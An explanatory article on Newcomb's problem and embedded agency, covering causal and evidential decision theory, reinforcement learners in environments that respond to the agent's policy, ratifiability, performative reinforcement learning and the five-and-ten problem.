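# Embedded agents and Newcomb-like problems: choosing a deterministic policy in a world that predicts you

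## Newcomb's problem and agents that are part of the world they model

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. In the problem, someone predicts the agent's choice beforehand and sets the payoffs according to the prediction. Unlike in most decision problems, the outcome therefore depends on what kind of chooser the agent is as well as on what it does. Philosophers have argued over the right choice for more than fifty years. The problem also matters to researchers who study learning machines, because the usual mathematics of such machines does not allow for a predictor of this kind.

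### The two boxes

A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nothing it does now can change how much money was put in the box.

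| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument favors taking both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more in either column and the agent is already in one of them. Another favors taking only one box, because a good predictor makes the top-left and bottom-right cells far more likely than the other two, and the one-boxer's likely cell pays a thousand times as much as the two-boxer's.

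William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, through a mathematician both men knew. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973, and so many readers wrote in that he turned over his March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick for a reply. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Most of the rest held that the situation was impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended some form of cheating.

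In Nozick's restatement in that column, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will let some random event decide. Many later versions drop this clause. Without it, the rule for filling the box covers only two forecasts, neither of which fits an agent who tosses a coin.

### Two ways to compute an expected payoff

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both tell the agent to choose the act with the highest expected payoff, that is, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two formulas side by side. Applied to the boxes, with *a* for the act and *u* for the payoff, they come to this:

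EDT: value of *a* = P(full | *a*) · *u*(full, *a*) + P(empty | *a*) · *u*(empty, *a*)

CDT: value of *a* = P(full) · *u*(full, *a*) + P(empty) · *u*(empty, *a*)

The vertical bar means "given that". EDT treats the act as evidence about the box, so it uses the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes this act. CDT treats the act as an intervention from outside, which is not evidence about anything that came before it, so the probability of a full box is the same for every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports an older account of the difference by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the evidential quantity measures an act's value as news and the causal quantity measures how well the act brings about what the agent wants.

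Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the contrast using a population of thousands of people facing the boxes. The evidential figure for one-boxing is the average winnings of those who one-box. The causal figure is the average the whole population would win if some outside force made everybody one-box after the predictor had finished.

Suppose now that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. (Nozick's opening paragraph has only "almost certainly", with no figure.) Everitt and colleagues start the agent off with even odds on whether the box is full. They assume that an agent facing a full box turns out to be a one-boxer with probability 0.99, and that an agent facing an empty one turns out to be a two-boxer with the same probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a full box given one-boxing:

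(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The same calculation for two-boxing gives 0.01. EDT therefore values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it recommends one-boxing. CDT keeps the probability of a full box at 0.5 for both acts. It values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so it recommends two-boxing. This recommendation doesn't depend on the even odds, because for any probability *q* that the agent gives to a full box, CDT values one-boxing at *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more.

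EDT's verdict depends on the predictor's accuracy. With accuracy *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents had worked out this figure, and Nozick remarked that it holds only for someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last. For such a person, the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

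Gardner's column gives Nozick's reason for taking CDT seriously even though it ignores such good evidence. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them had a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball to avoid bad news about his health. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because the man's career will not change whether he has the gene. The agent in Newcomb's problem likewise cannot change what is in the opaque box. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree mainly about whether the two cases are alike, and Sjölander still finds no consensus on problems with accurate predictors.

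Everitt and colleagues explain the disagreement in terms of classical expected utility theory, which they attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage. In that theory, a decision problem comes with a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. The description of Newcomb's problem does not specify these distributions. CDT and EDT fill them in differently, and the classical theory provides no way to choose between them.

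### Policies, histories and environments

The standard mathematics of learning agents makes the same demand as Savage's theory and repeats it at every step. A vending machine with two buttons is enough to show the parts. On each turn the agent presses left or right, which is its *action*, and then receives a snack or nothing, which is its *observation*. The *history* is the record so far, for instance "left, nothing, left, snack". The *environment* is a function that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. In this machine the left button might yield a snack with probability 0.8 and the right button with probability 0.3, whatever happened earlier. Writing A for the set of actions and O for the set of observations, the environment has the type

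(A × O)* × A → ΔO

where the star stands for a finite sequence of any length and ΔO for the set of probability distributions over observations.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A *deterministic policy* assigns exactly one action to each history. For example, the agent might press left first, then press the same button again after a snack and the other one after nothing. A *stochastic policy* assigns a probability to each action, such as a 0.7 probability of pressing left on every turn, and a random draw determines which button the agent presses.

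A deterministic policy can be written as a function of the observations alone, because anyone who knows the policy and the observations can work out the actions. An agent that plays for two turns can face three situations: the start, the turn after a snack and the turn after nothing. With two buttons to choose from in each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies. A stochastic policy can't be written this way, because its actions are drawn at random and the same observation can follow either button. It needs five probabilities, one for the start and one for each of the four possible first turns, and each can take any value between 0 and 1.

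The most important feature of the environment is that its inputs are the history and the action drawn, but not the policy. If one agent was certain to press left and another pressed left because a coin came up heads, both face the same 0.8. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of model dualistic, meaning that the agent influences its environment only through its actions and the environment holds no other information about the agent. They add that the assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which helps explain why it is so common.

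### The agent inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates the dualistic picture with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can look for the presses that lead to the best result. He is also large enough to hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game.

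Their second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect, with no controller or screen separating her from the rest of it. Her action is itself a fact about the world, and she will take only one, so it is no longer obvious what it means for her to compare it with the alternatives. (An agent that has beliefs about its own actions faces further difficulties.) Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an *embedded agent*: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. They warn that the four are entangled, and predictors are a good example.

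A predictor needs only room for a model of the agent and some access to the agent other than through its actions. Nothing in Emmy's situation rules out either. She is only a part of the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, but the world is larger than she is and has room for a detailed model of her, or for a second Emmy. Facts about her can also reach the rest of the world by any physical route, such as a scan of her brain, a copy of her program on someone else's disk, or a conversation with the people who built her. The only information Alexei's game receives about him is which buttons he presses, so a predictor in his situation would have to come from outside the game's rules.

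A situation can have the structure of Newcomb's problem even if nobody is trying to predict anyone's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the two are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Each twin's choice is strong evidence of the other's but has no effect on it, just as the choice in Newcomb's problem is strong evidence of whether the box is filled but has no effect on its contents. People are at best approximately alike, but programs can be identical, and Demski and Garrabrant ask what a robot should do when another robot has the same source code and has had the same experiences.

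Everitt and colleagues argue that weaker predictors are common. Spouses guess whether their partners are faithful, employers whether the people they hire are honest, and parents what their children are about to do. The paper has no measurements of how accurate such guesses are, but the argument needs little accuracy when the stakes are lopsided enough, as the threshold of 0.5005 shows. Everitt and colleagues note that artificial agents are potentially even more predictable, since a predictor may have their source code.

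Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the more recent examples of self-driving cars whose driving style other road users come to anticipate and recommendation systems whose users adapt to the system's known behaviour. The standard framework can handle a driver who expects the car to yield only because she has watched it yield before, since the car's past actions are part of the history. The framework fails when the prediction depends on information that the past actions do not reveal, such as the car's published specification or a simulation that its maker has run.

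The vending machine is a simple example of this failure. Suppose an attendant reads the agent's program before opening time. If the program would press left again after a first failure, the attendant stocks the left column well, and the left button yields a snack with probability 0.8. If the program would switch to the right, the attendant stocks the left column badly, and the probability is 0.1. Now compare an agent that always presses left with one that presses left first and switches after a failure. On the first turn, both have an empty history and press left, but their chances of a snack are 0.8 and 0.1. An environment of the standard type assigns a single distribution to each history and action, so none can describe this machine for both agents. Adding a hidden variable for the stock level does not help, because its probabilities would still have to change with the agent's program.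 The first agent may well get its snack at once, and then it never uses the instruction that made the snack likely, "press left again after a failure".

In the sense relevant to learning agents, a *Newcomb-like problem* is a decision problem whose outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. Aryal and colleagues use the idea in this form, following earlier work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Philosophers often use the phrase more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the essential feature as a correlation between an inferior act and a good state that the act does not bring about. This definition includes Nozick's case of the man with the uncertain father, although nobody in that story examines how the man decides. Newcomb's own problem fits both definitions. Its policy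 has a single entry because the agent faces only one situation. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes the version with a perfect predictor as a function of that entry. The policy "one-box" always leads to $1,000,000, the policy "two-box" always leads to $1,000, and the $1,001,000 outcome never occurs.

Embedded agents have a second difficulty, which affects any attempt to fix the first. A Bayesian learner starts with a range of hypotheses and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for such a learner assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An agent that is smaller than its world, and part of it, can hardly meet that condition. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host raised both difficulties when he introduced the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with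 Alex Appel. In this theory of learning agents, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and is judged by its worst member. The host asked how an agent should act when the truth may lie outside everything it can consider, and how it should act when the environment can simulate its future choices and treat it better or worse now because of them.

Alexei's next button press is enough to represent him, since the game receives nothing else from him. Emmy's next action is not enough, because the outcome may depend on what she would have done in a situation that never arises. A stochastic policy captures more about her, but a predictor who knows the whole policy still knows only the probability of each action, not which one she will take. A deterministic policy gives the predictor a definite action to forecast, but only by preventing her from randomizing. This leaves the question of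 how to represent an agent when the world can predict it.

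## Why learning the value of each action fails when the world responds to the policy

Reinforcement learning usually represents an agent by a stochastic policy, and many of its best-known methods improve that policy by learning how much reward each action tends to bring. These methods work well when the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that when the environment also responds to the policy, such methods can settle on a bad policy or never settle.

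### Tables of action values

The simplest of these methods keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, where a *state* is the agent's current situation. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. After every action, the agent moves the entry a little way towards what it has just experienced. In the version known as Q-learning, the rule is

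new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) · old Q(*s*, *a*) + α · (*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′))

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The vending machine with two buttons has a single state, so γ can be 0, and each entry is then a weighted average of past rewards. If a snack is worth 1, the entries end up near 0.8 for the left button and 0.3 for the right.

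The agent also needs a rule for turning the table into choices. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of the others. A *softmax* agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is called the temperature. As the temperature falls, the agent goes from choosing almost evenly to nearly always taking the action with the highest entry. Designers usually lower ε or β over time so that the agent explores early and later relies on what it has learned.

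The standard environment for such an agent is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. The table can therefore pool rewards earned under different policies.

### Adding the policy to the environment

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* by making the agent's policy π, including all its action probabilities, an input to the environment. The next state comes from T(*s*, *a*, π) and the reward from R(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π). An MDP is the special case in which neither function depends on π. Both functions must also be defined for actions that π never takes.

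Their main example is a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Its developers have it choose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the developers conclude that careful driving is better. They then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the value of a careful day for a car that is careful half the time, but not the value of always driving carefully.

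Bell and colleagues stress that the other drivers may respond in any way, rational or not, whereas game theory usually assumes that each player chooses the best reply. They also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, because most of a car's surroundings react to its actions rather than its policy.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and smaller sums of money. The clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The expected rewards are then:

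- one-boxing: 10*p*
- two-boxing: 5 + 10*p*
- the policy as a whole: *p* · 10*p* + (1 − *p*) · (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every value of *p*, but the policy as a whole earns its maximum of 10 at *p* = 1 and its minimum of 5 at *p* = 0.

This predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of its random draw. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. An ordinary MDP can model that version, because the action alone then determines the chances of a full box. If the forecast is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing pays 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and two-boxing pays 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15 = 5.1, whatever the agent's policy. A table of action values can represent these payoffs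 correctly, which may explain why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with maximum expected utility in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, because these can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone who has the source code may know the distribution they draw from.

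### How the learner slides to two-boxing

Consider a softmax agent that starts at a high temperature and cools slowly enough for its table to keep up with its policy. At first it chooses evenly, so *p* = 0.5. The predictor fills the box half the time, one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10. The table comes to show a gap of 5 in favour of two-boxing. As the temperature falls, this gap counts for more, and the agent one-boxes less often. The predictor then fills the box less often too, which lowers both entries by the same amount and leaves the gap at 5. For a gap of 5, the softmax rule gives *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(5/β)), which produces the following path:

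| Temperature β | Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The agent's income falls by a third while it keeps shifting towards the action that pays more. Every entry in the table is always accurate, but the table has no entry for the effect of *p* on the predictor, so the agent cannot connect its falling income with its own change of policy.

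The same example breaks Bellman's optimality equation, on which Q-learning rests. In an MDP, the value V of each state under the best policy satisfies

V(*s*) = max over *a* of the expected value of [*r* + γ · V(*s*′)]

This means that the best policy earns as much as taking the best action now and following the best policy afterward. If some action did better, the agent could improve by switching to it. With one state and γ = 0, the equation requires a policy's average reward to equal the highest reward that any action would give under that policy. Always one-boxing earns 10, but two-boxing under that policy would give 15, so the best policy fails this test. Always two-boxing earns 5 and one-boxing under it would give 0, so always two-boxing passes. The equation therefore picks out the worst policy available. The reward of 15 requires a full box, and the predictor is certain to fill the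 box only for an agent that never takes both, so an agent that switched to two-boxing to collect the 15 would get 5.

### Ratifiable policies

Always two-boxing is stable because an agent that follows it has no reason to do anything else. Philosophers call a decision with this kind of stability *ratifiable*, and they disagree about whether rational decisions must be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues adapt the idea by treating the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward of all available actions, given that the agent is following this policy. It is *weakly ratifiable* if the actions it takes all have the same expected reward, even if some action it never takes has a higher one.

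In their Newcomb problem, only "always two-box" is strongly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy, including "always one-box", is weakly ratifiable, because weak ratifiability compares only the actions a policy takes, and a deterministic policy takes just one in each state. Some problems have a best policy that is not even weakly ratifiable. In one of their examples, one action always pays 1 more than the other, but both payoffs drop steeply as the agent's probabilities move away from 50/50. The best policy takes the better action with probability 101/200, so it still takes the worse one almost half the time.

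Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns learners that meet two conditions. First, the learner's probability of choosing actions with the highest values in its table must approach 1 over time. Second, if its policy converges, the table must converge to the true action values under that policy. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Suppose the policy converged to one that regularly took an inferior action. The table would eventually show that the action was inferior, and the learner would stop taking it, so the policy could not have converged to that limit.

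The condition on the table holds for Q-learning and two common variants if the learner keeps trying every action, uses suitable learning rates and faces an environment that responds continuously to its policy. The theorem also covers learners that replace the table with a neural network, as long as the network's estimates converge to the true values. A learner that stops trying some actions early needs accurate values only for the actions it keeps taking, so the policy it converges to is only guaranteed to be weakly ratifiable. Such a learner can keep one-boxing forever because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay 15.

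A ratifiable policy can still be a poor one. Suppose two players follow the same policy, and each chooses *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable. They earn 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively, and the theorem doesn't rule out a learner ending up at any of them. In symmetric games of this kind, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

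A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment is *continuous*, meaning that small changes in the action probabilities produce only small changes in transitions and rewards. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each policy produces an environment, and continuity guarantees that at least one policy is among the best for the environment it produces.

Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose the attendant of the vending machine fills only the left column if the agent's probability of pressing left is below one half, and only the right column otherwise. If the probability is below one half, left is the better button, so a ratifiable policy would have to press it every time. If the probability is one half or more, right is better, so a ratifiable policy would never press left. Both cases are contradictory, so no policy is ratifiable.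 Bell and colleagues defend continuity by arguing that a predictor often can't read exact probabilities off a program and has to estimate them by running it repeatedly. Even the attendant's all-or-nothing rule then becomes continuous, because when the probability is near one half, the estimate can fall on either side.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy can exist without any learner being able to reach it. An ε-greedy agent always favours one action, so it cannot converge when the only ratifiable policy mixes actions evenly, as in Death in Damascus, a problem about fleeing from someone who predicts the destination. A softmax agent can mix evenly, but Bell and colleagues built a case, the *Repellor Problem*, in which it doesn't converge either. There are three actions arranged in a circle, and the expected reward of action *i* is

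π(next action) + 4 · 13³ · π(action *i*) · D

Here D is the product of π(*j*) − 1/4 over the three actions if each has a probability of at least 1/4, and zero otherwise. The only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. Close to that policy, the second term is large and gives an action a higher reward the more often the agent takes it. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The agent therefore learns to take the first action even more often, which moves it further from equal probabilities. By the theorem, the policy almost surely never converges if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all actions and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences in the table. A softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero meets the last condition.

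The Repellor Problem is contrived, so it matters how often simpler problems cause the same trouble. Bell and colleagues first simulated softmax agents in an uneven version of Death in Damascus, in which escaping pays 10, being caught in Aleppo pays 5 and being caught in Damascus pays nothing. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They made the temperature fall as a negative power of the number of steps, and ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 steps at each of many cooling speeds. A trial succeeded if the agent's learned value for Aleppo ended at 5.5 or more. That value would be 5 for an agent that always went to Aleppo and about 6.7 for one at the ratifiable policy. The agents reliably succeeded when the cooling was slow enough.

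Rock-paper-scissors gave a worse result when losing carried a large penalty. The opponent chose each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent got 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with ε fixed at 0.01, the agents kept switching their preferred move, in cycles that grew longer. Five runs with softmax agents also showed no sign of convergence. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent ever converges in this game.

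An agent's policy can keep changing while the share of the time it spends on each action converges. Bell and colleagues study this in problems with one state, for learners whose exploration goes to zero. They show that if the shares converge, all actions whose shares stay above zero in the limit must have the same reward, where each action's reward is what the agent gets by always taking it. In the Newcomb problem, always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so if the shares converge, the agent must end up choosing one of the two actions nearly all the time.

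That action need not be two-boxing. Take an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 that begins by favouring one-boxing and records the average past reward for each action. One-boxing earns it about 9.9. The first time it experiments with taking both boxes, the opaque box is almost certainly full, and the agent gets 15. It then switches to two-boxing, and the predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty. After two rewards of 5, the average for two-boxing has dropped to 8.3, and the agent goes back to one-boxing until its next experiment. Its policy never converges, but it one-boxes most of the time. An agent that begins by favouring two-boxing usually keeps doing so, because its rare experiments with one-boxing nearly always find an empty box. The theorem on ratifiable policies therefore rules out settling on one-boxing, but how much a learner loses depends on its starting point and how it explores.

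### Later work on policies that change their environment

Most of the follow-up research calls a model or policy *performative* if deploying it changes its environment. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studied prediction models that developers retrain whenever the data shift in response to the last model, and identified the points where retraining no longer changes the model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to policies. It calls a policy *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, and *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once the environment has responded. In a problem with one state, "performatively stable" means the same as "strongly ratifiable".

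An example from Mandal and colleagues has the same flaw as Newcomb's problem in a milder form. If the agent takes action *a* with probability θ, then *a* pays 1/2 − εθ and *b* pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Action *b* is better whenever θ is above zero, so the stable policy is always to take *b*, which earns 1/2. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 earns more, 1/2 + ε/8 on average. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy, the analogue of two-boxing, if the environment changes gently enough and the objective includes a sufficiently strong smoothing term.

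Two recent papers aim for the optimal policy instead. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) works with methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. The ordinary calculation of that direction holds the environment fixed. In the Newcomb example it gives 10*p* − (5 + 10*p*) = −5, so the learner one-boxes less, even though the true average, 5 + 5*p*, rises at a rate of +5. The ordinary calculation leaves out 10, the rate at which both payoffs grow with *p* because the predictor fills the box more often. The paper's general formula adds one term for the policy's effect on rewards and another for its effect on transitions. In simulations, the corrected method earned clearly more than methods that aim for stability. The convergence guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest, because it only brings the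 learner to within roughly 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, which is as much as any agent could earn in total if no reward exceeds 1.

To use the extra terms, the agent needs a model of how the environment responds to it. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid needing a model by deploying slightly different policies and comparing their rewards. An agent that tried *p* = 0.5 and then *p* = 0.6 in the Newcomb problem would see its average reward rise from 7.5 to 8 and learn to one-box more often, without modeling the predictor. Chen and Huang prove that their method gets as close as desired to the optimal policy with a reasonable amount of computation. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, and that the agent receives a bonus for randomizing that is large compared with the environment's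 response. The bonus also changes the goal, because the best policy under it always keeps some randomness.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption of continuity. There may then be no single stable policy, so the agent draws a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. Mandal shows that a learner can always make such a mixture *locally* stable, meaning that no small change to its policies would help in the environments those policies produce. A mixture is *globally* stable if no change of any size would help, and Mandal constructs a problem in which every mixture falls short of this by a fixed margin. Neither property makes the learner one-box, because Mandal's test compares the mixture with an alternative policy in the environments the mixture has produced,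 not in those the alternative would produce. In the Newcomb example, always two-boxing beats a mixture by five times the mixture's average probability of one-boxing, so only a mixture that never one-boxes is stable.

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which include most reinforcement learning used to train language models, for future work. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a small test in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. For each version, the training procedure sampled 16 responses, scored each by what its choice would earn on average against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Training pushed the model towards defection. If a share *c* of a large group cooperates, cooperating earns 2*c* − 1, defecting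 earns 2*c*, and the group as a whole averages *c*. Defecting is better by 1 at every *c*, although everyone does best at *c* = 1, so the arithmetic is the same as in the Newcomb example.

The model's stated opinions changed too. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The experimenters chose an artificial set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models directly on such dilemmas. The result is therefore better evidence of which way this kind of training pushes a model than of how strong the push would be in practice.

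All of these failures come from assigning values to actions while the environment responds to the whole policy. An alternative is to assign values to policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that does this converges to the policy with the highest expected reward among those it considers. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent also assigns values to policies. However, there are far more policies than actions, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent might face. Researchers have begun to train networks that estimate a policy's expected reward from a description of the policy, which could spare the agent from trying each one, but Bell and colleagues considered it an open question how practical that would be.

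## Why an agent's beliefs about its own actions cause trouble

A learner that assigns values to whole policies still has to work out what would happen under a policy it does not follow. One approach gives the agent a single probability distribution over the whole world, including its own behaviour. The agent then evaluates each option by conditioning on it, as EDT does. This seems to suit an agent that is part of its world, because nobody has to specify a boundary between the agent and its environment. However, the probabilities that the agent assigns to its own actions cause problems.

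### Actions with probability zero

The probability of an outcome given an action *a* is a fraction:

P(outcome | *a*) = P(outcome and *a*) / P(*a*)

A deterministic agent will take only one of its available actions. If its distribution describes the world accurately enough, all the other actions have probability zero, and conditioning on any of them gives 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conclude that conditioning cannot identify the best action in such a case. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent is in this position if it knows its own source code, because standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what the code will do.

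The *five-and-ten problem* is the simplest example. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. It then gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so calculating the expected payoff of that action means dividing by zero. The payoff is undefined, and the laws of probability allow any value for it. If the agent's method of reasoning sets the value at $0, the agent takes the $5. Its prediction was correct, and because it never takes the $10, it never sees evidence against the $0 estimate.

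Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that makes this mistake by valid logic. The agent has its own source code and that of a tiny universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking the $5 leads to *x*, and taking the $10 leads to *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

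1. Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.

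S therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. An agent that tried short proofs first and acted on whatever it found would take the $10 here, because the sensible proof is very short. They warn that this stops helping as the universe's code becomes harder to predict, because the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does.

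### Acting at random

A real agent is never quite certain what it will do, because its hardware can fail. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities defined but not useful. Suppose the agent will take the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, a one-in-a-million event, and repairs cost $8. If the agent takes the $10, it must be damaged, so it values that action at only $2 and takes the $5 instead. A higher chance of damage would not change the result, because taking the $10 would still be a sure sign of damage. The correlation is real, but the damage is a possible cause of taking the $10, and the agent needs to know the effects of taking it.

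A stronger remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, as the ε-greedy learners do. If it takes the $10 on purpose in 1 percent of rounds, only about one in 10,000 choices of the $10 comes from a damaged agent, and the estimated value of the $10 rises to just under $10. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. They suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

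This remedy works for the five-and-ten problem if the agent faces it often enough, but it can fail when someone is predicting the agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who will not steal. The interviewer may fail to predict a theft caused by a rare random draw, or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. The agent then learns from experience that stealing is profitable, although an agent that stole regularly would never get the job. The ε-greedy one-boxer made the same mistake when it first tried two-boxing and got 15.

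Predictors cause further trouble if they reveal their forecasts. Suppose an agent would go left if told "you will go left" and right if told "you will go right". Either forecast would come true, so the predictor can choose the agent's action by choosing which forecast to announce. An agent that always does the opposite of what is forecast cannot be steered this way, since an accurate predictor could not announce any forecast to it.

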